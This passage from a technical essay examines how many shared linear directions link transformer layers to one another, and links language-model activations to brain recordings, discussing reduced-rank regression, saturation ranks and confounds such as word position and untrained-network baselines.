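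This relies on the strict assumptions that the number of shared directions is known, the sharing is exact, every covariance matrix is well conditioned, and the fits are independent. The fits aren't independent if they all use the same tokens and labels. If the 32 fits had identical errors, combining them would be no better than using one, and the 3° above would become about 17°. Giving each layer its own documents makes the label errors independent, provided the documents are independent of each other. With a million tokens, each layer would get 31,250, which is more than its 4,096 dimensions, and the formula gives about 4°. With 50,000 tokens, each layer would get only 1,563, which is too few.

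A shared subspace helps when labels for a new concept are scarce. For activations with equal variances, Cai and colleagues show that a probe restricted to an estimated r-dimensional subspace and trained on m new examples has excess error at most a constant times σ²r/m + ‖b‖² sin²Θ, where σ² is the noise variance, b is the true coefficient vector, and Θ is the angle between the estimated and true subspaces. With 5 directions, 500 examples, σ = ‖b‖ = 1, and an angle of 17°, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.09, so a better estimate of the subspace would reduce the error more than extra labels would.

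### Shared directions from weights alone

Weights offer a way to look for shared directions without any regression. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, starts from the matrices through which components read from and write to the residual stream. For a reading matrix R and a writing matrix W, the coupling coefficient is

‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖)

The measure is 0 if the reading head uses nothing that the writing head adds. If the two heads had random orientations, its square would average exactly 1/p. In seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70% to 89% of pairs of attention heads were at least two standard deviations from this chance level, some above it and some below.

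Wang finds directions that many components share by summing XXᵀ, where X is now a weight matrix, over the embedding matrices and every head's query, key, value and output matrices. Dividing each term by its trace makes all matrices count equally. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the directions that heads use most. From the top ten, Wang picks the two that relate most strongly to token position compared with token identity, because copying from earlier text depends on position.

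The test was to delete this two-dimensional plane from the stream at every layer. The prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure was how much better a model predicted the copy than the original. The table shows the percentage of this advantage that each deletion destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text:

| Model | Plane from weights | Activation PCA | Random plane |
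|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

In the two GPT-2 models, deleting the plane computed from weights reduced copying about as much as activation PCA did, with far less damage to ordinary prediction. The Pythia results are much weaker evidence for a plane specific to copying, because a rise in loss of more than 8 leaves the model barely able to predict text. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Random planes are also an easy baseline to beat, as random subspaces were for patching. Wang excluded a seventh model, GPT-Neo, because deleting random planes destroyed 60% to 98% of its copying advantage.

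The method is not purely weight-based for Pythia either. These models have no matrix of position embeddings, so Wang estimated the positional signal from activations. In Pythia 160M, taking the two leading eigenvectors without regard to position destroyed 46% of the advantage, compared with 95.8% when position was taken into account.

Like separate fits, the pooled matrix relies on a common basis, but it stays at 4,096 by 4,096 however many layers the model has. Correlated tokens and noisy labels cannot affect the eigenvectors, because the calculation uses no text. However, coupling measures only what components could pass to each other, so a direction can have strong weights and almost no variance in real activations. Regression has the opposite weakness, because it can find information that no later component reads. The plane does not come from the regression data, so its angle to a fitted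 input subspace is a fair test of whether the two methods agree.

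## Predicting brain recordings from model activations

Neuroscientists use these regressions to relate language models to brains. They record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, then predict the recordings from a model's activations on the transcript. The theory for noisy responses suits brain recordings better than it suits a later layer's activations. But the noise is large, which limits how many directions a fit can find.

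### Communication subspaces

Reduced-rank regression became well known in neuroscience through a 2019 study by João Semedo and colleagues, who examined V1 and V2, two connected areas of the visual cortex. According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), the researchers recorded both areas while an animal saw the same image repeatedly, then used the method to find which variations in V1 activity predicted V2 activity. A few directions in V1 activity were enough to predict V2 activity, and the researchers called their span a communication subspace. The strongest patterns in V1 were not necessarily the ones that predicted V2. The researchers found no such subspace when they predicted one group of V1 neurons from another, which suggests that the low rank between areas was not an artefact of the method.

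Wu and Pillow consider the term misleading, partly because the signals could be travelling from V2 back to V1. They also point out that Semedo and colleagues fitted each image separately, so the two areas could still share many directions overall. If fits for eight images each found two directions, and no two fits had any in common, the total could be 16.

Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of these recordings, using the activity of 111 V1 neurons to predict that of 37 V2 neurons, so the rank could be at most 37. In tenfold cross-validation, standard reduced-rank regression predicted best at rank 4. Adding a ridge penalty with λ = 5,000 improved the predictions at every rank from 1 to 10 and raised the best rank to 7. This increase came from the change of estimator, since the recording was the same.

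The estimated rank also depends on the selection rule. Semedo and colleagues chose the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the best. The rank chosen this way is never higher than the best-performing rank, and Wu and Pillow note that it varies less between splits of the data.

### Three sets of recordings

Paris and Finn applied ridge reduced-rank regression to language-model activations and three datasets:

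| Dataset | Participants | What they heard | Responses in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 9 | A 30-minute podcast | 1,200 electrodes |
| Cars 2 | 3 | A film with about 8,000 words | 439 electrodes |
| fMRI | 8 | Spoken stories over five sessions | 618,587 voxels |

A voxel is a small block of brain tissue in which fMRI measures changes related to blood flow. For the electrodes, the researchers used activity between 70 and 200 Hz and treated each time lag around a word as a separate response. Neighbouring lags carry similar information, but with 128 lags per electrode, the film data have 56,192 responses, too many for their number alone to force the rank to be low.

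The activations came from GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, at five depths in each model. A GPT-2 with random weights and GloVe, a set of fixed 300-dimensional word vectors, served as controls. The procedure at each rank k was:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the activations to all the responses, and find its rank-k input subspace as in ordinary reduced-rank regression.
2. Describe that subspace with perpendicular unit vectors, so that the lengths of the original directions do not affect the next penalty.
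3. Project the activations onto the subspace, fit a new ridge regression, and correlate its predictions with held-out recordings.

The ranks ranged from 1 to the full width of the activations, and most were double the previous one. For comparison, Paris and Finn ran step 3 on the leading principal components of the activations.

The penalties allow the refit in step 3 to use a different amount of shrinkage at each rank. Without them, it would reproduce the ordinary reduced-rank fit. This flexibility may partly explain why low-rank fits often predicted better than ridge regression on the full activations. The PCA fits also had a newly chosen penalty at each rank but showed no such improvement, so choosing directions for their predictive value probably helped too.

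### The saturation rank

Paris and Finn summarised each performance-versus-rank curve by its saturation rank. At each rank, they computed the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the correlations across electrodes or voxels. The saturation rank is the smallest rank at which all five percentiles reach 99% of their own maximum, ignoring any whose maximum is 0.005 or less.

For the podcast, the average of 20 directions is the rank at which performance levels off. Reduced-rank regression also needed only tens of directions in the other two datasets, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Paris and Finn describe the result as full performance from 1% to 3% of the dimensions, but the percentage depends heavily on the model's width. Twenty directions are 2.6% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.5% of Llama's 4,096.

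The finding that reduced-rank regression saturates earlier than PCA is more robust than the figure of 20. It held at every threshold tested, and the gap grew as the threshold became stricter. But removing the 0.005 cutoff raised the saturation rank by about 1,000 for some combinations of model and layer. When the best correlation is almost zero, the location of the curve's peak can be due to chance.

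The saturation rank does not measure how well the model predicts the brain, because each percentile is compared with its own maximum. A fit that explains 1% of the variance and one that explains 50% can both saturate at rank 20. It would be useful to report the rank with Wu and Pillow's communication fraction, ‖XB‖²/‖Y‖², which is the share of variance explained.

In *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, Antonello, Turek and colleagues (2021) compared many language representations and found a low-dimensional structure whose main dimension broadly matched known language-processing hierarchies in the brain. Because this structure describes how different representations relate to one another, it does not tell us how many directions within a single model's activations predict the brain.

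### Transfer to other people and other texts

To test whether participants share these directions, Paris and Finn learned the subspace from all but one person and then ran only step 3 for the person left out. In the podcast and fMRI data, the transferred subspace needed about as many dimensions as one learned with that person's recordings included. The difference was larger for the film, where the subspace could be learned from only two people. In all three datasets, the transferred subspace saturated at a much lower rank than PCA.

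This transfer is good evidence that the directions generalize beyond one person's brain. But the participants within a dataset heard the same material, so any feature of the sound that affects everyone could also produce transfer. Loudness was easier to decode from the reduced-rank subspace than from a PCA subspace of equal size, even though the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that the subspace contains linguistic features that vary with loudness.

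Transfer between datasets was weaker, as measured by the area under the curve of performance against log rank, with each curve scaled to its own maximum. For all six ordered pairs of datasets, a subspace learned on another dataset did worse than one learned on the same dataset but better than transferred principal components.

Differences between the texts may account for some of this loss. PCA does not use brain data, so its loss on transfer measures how much the activations change between texts. Across 184 combinations of model, layer and dataset pair, the two losses had a correlation of 0.58, so one accounts for about a third of the variance in the other. The 184 points come from only six dataset pairs, so they provide less evidence than 184 independent points would.

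The recording method also seems to matter. Paris and Finn measured which word and sound features were easier to decode from the reduced-rank subspace than from PCA. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.70 between the two electrode datasets, but at −0.11 and −0.12 between each of these and fMRI.

### What an untrained network predicts

The control with random weights makes the low rank harder to interpret. The table shows how many electrodes or voxels GPT-2 predicted significantly better than chance:

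| Depth | Podcast, random | Podcast, trained | fMRI, random | fMRI, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350 | 275 | 144,979 | 296,089 |
| 25% | 197 | 435 | 316,842 | 342,502 |
| 50% | 128 | 467 | 307,353 | 334,932 |
| 75% | 127 | 535 | 294,695 | 343,213 |
| 100% | 90 | 541 | 284,196 | 317,423 |

Training makes a large difference for the podcast electrodes at every depth after the first. In the fMRI data, however, the random network predicted 86% to 93% as many voxels as the trained one at those depths. Significant prediction of fMRI therefore doesn't require a model that has learned language, though these counts don't measure how accurate the predictions were. Paris and Finn also report low-rank prediction for the random network.

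A random network still gives different vectors to different words and positions. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, used three other datasets to test whether such simple information is enough to explain the brain predictions. Position in the text and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. They also accounted for over 80% of the variance that the trained model explained in two datasets (with GloVe added in the one where it helped), and nearly 100% in the third.

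A few simple quantities, such as position in the sentence, word rate and loudness, could therefore produce a low-rank fit. In all three of Paris and Finn's datasets, position was easier to decode at low ranks from the reduced-rank subspace than from the PCA subspace. However, position can also reflect real language processing, such as building up the meaning of a sentence. The percentages from Hadidi and colleagues also may not apply to these recordings. One could check by regressing all three quantities out of both the activations and the recordings, then repeating the reduced-rank fit.

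Hadidi and colleagues also found that when neighbouring moments were split at random between training and test data, a baseline with no language information predicted the brain recordings as well as GPT-2 XL or better. The baseline encoded only which passage a sample came from and which samples were close in time. Its score fell to zero when the test blocks were contiguous. Paris and Finn avoided this problem by testing on contiguous blocks of words or whole stories.

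### Why more data should raise the rank

A direction must stand out from the noise before a fit can use it, and more data makes weaker directions usable. At a typical speaking rate of 170 words a minute, the podcast would contain about 5,000 words. Using four fifths of them for training gives 4,000 words, fewer than Llama's 4,096 dimensions. At that sample size, many weak directions could be real but impossible to estimate.

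The 99% rule also misses weak directions. For a least-squares prediction, the squared correlation is the share of variance explained, so a prediction with 99% of the best correlation explains 98% of the variance that the best prediction explains, and any number of directions can share the remaining 2%.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found such a tail in fMRI responses to about 10,000 natural images per person. They used repeated viewings to separate responses to the images from noise. The variance followed a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, with an exponent of about −1.6 in one participant. The dimensions that people shared spanned slightly more than two orders of magnitude, but that analysis could use only 766 images, and the researchers expect more images to reveal more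 shared dimensions.

Suppose the part of brain activity that a language model can predict had the same spectrum, with the j-th direction contributing variance in proportion to j^(−1.6). If the data allowed accurate estimates of the first few directions and none of the rest, the 99% rule would give these saturation ranks:

| Directions the data can estimate | Saturation rank |
|---|---|
| 50 | 34 |
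| 500 | 143 |
| All | about 400 |

The true number of directions is unlimited in every row, so a saturation rank of 20 is compatible with a long tail of weaker directions. The saturation rank is best read as a low estimate. It is not a strict lower bound, because a noisy curve can also peak at too high a rank, as happened without the 0.005 cutoff.

Vision may differ from language, and Gauthaman and colleagues measured all reliable responses to images, including any that a model could not predict. Their method would still be useful here, because averaging over groups of dimensions can reveal a signal too weak to detect in any one of them. For the podcast, a researcher could test whether directions 21 to 200 together predict anything in held-out recordings after accounting for the first 20.

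Paris and Finn leave open whether noisy recordings or missing information in the models limits the rank. Predicting one participant's recordings from another's with the same procedure could help answer this. If that fit stopped improving only at a much higher rank, the brains would share information that is missing from the model's activations or cannot be read from them linearly. If it also stopped improving at around 20, the recordings or the story would be the more likely limit. Repeating the original fit with a quarter, half and all of the words would show whether the rank is still rising at the current sample size.
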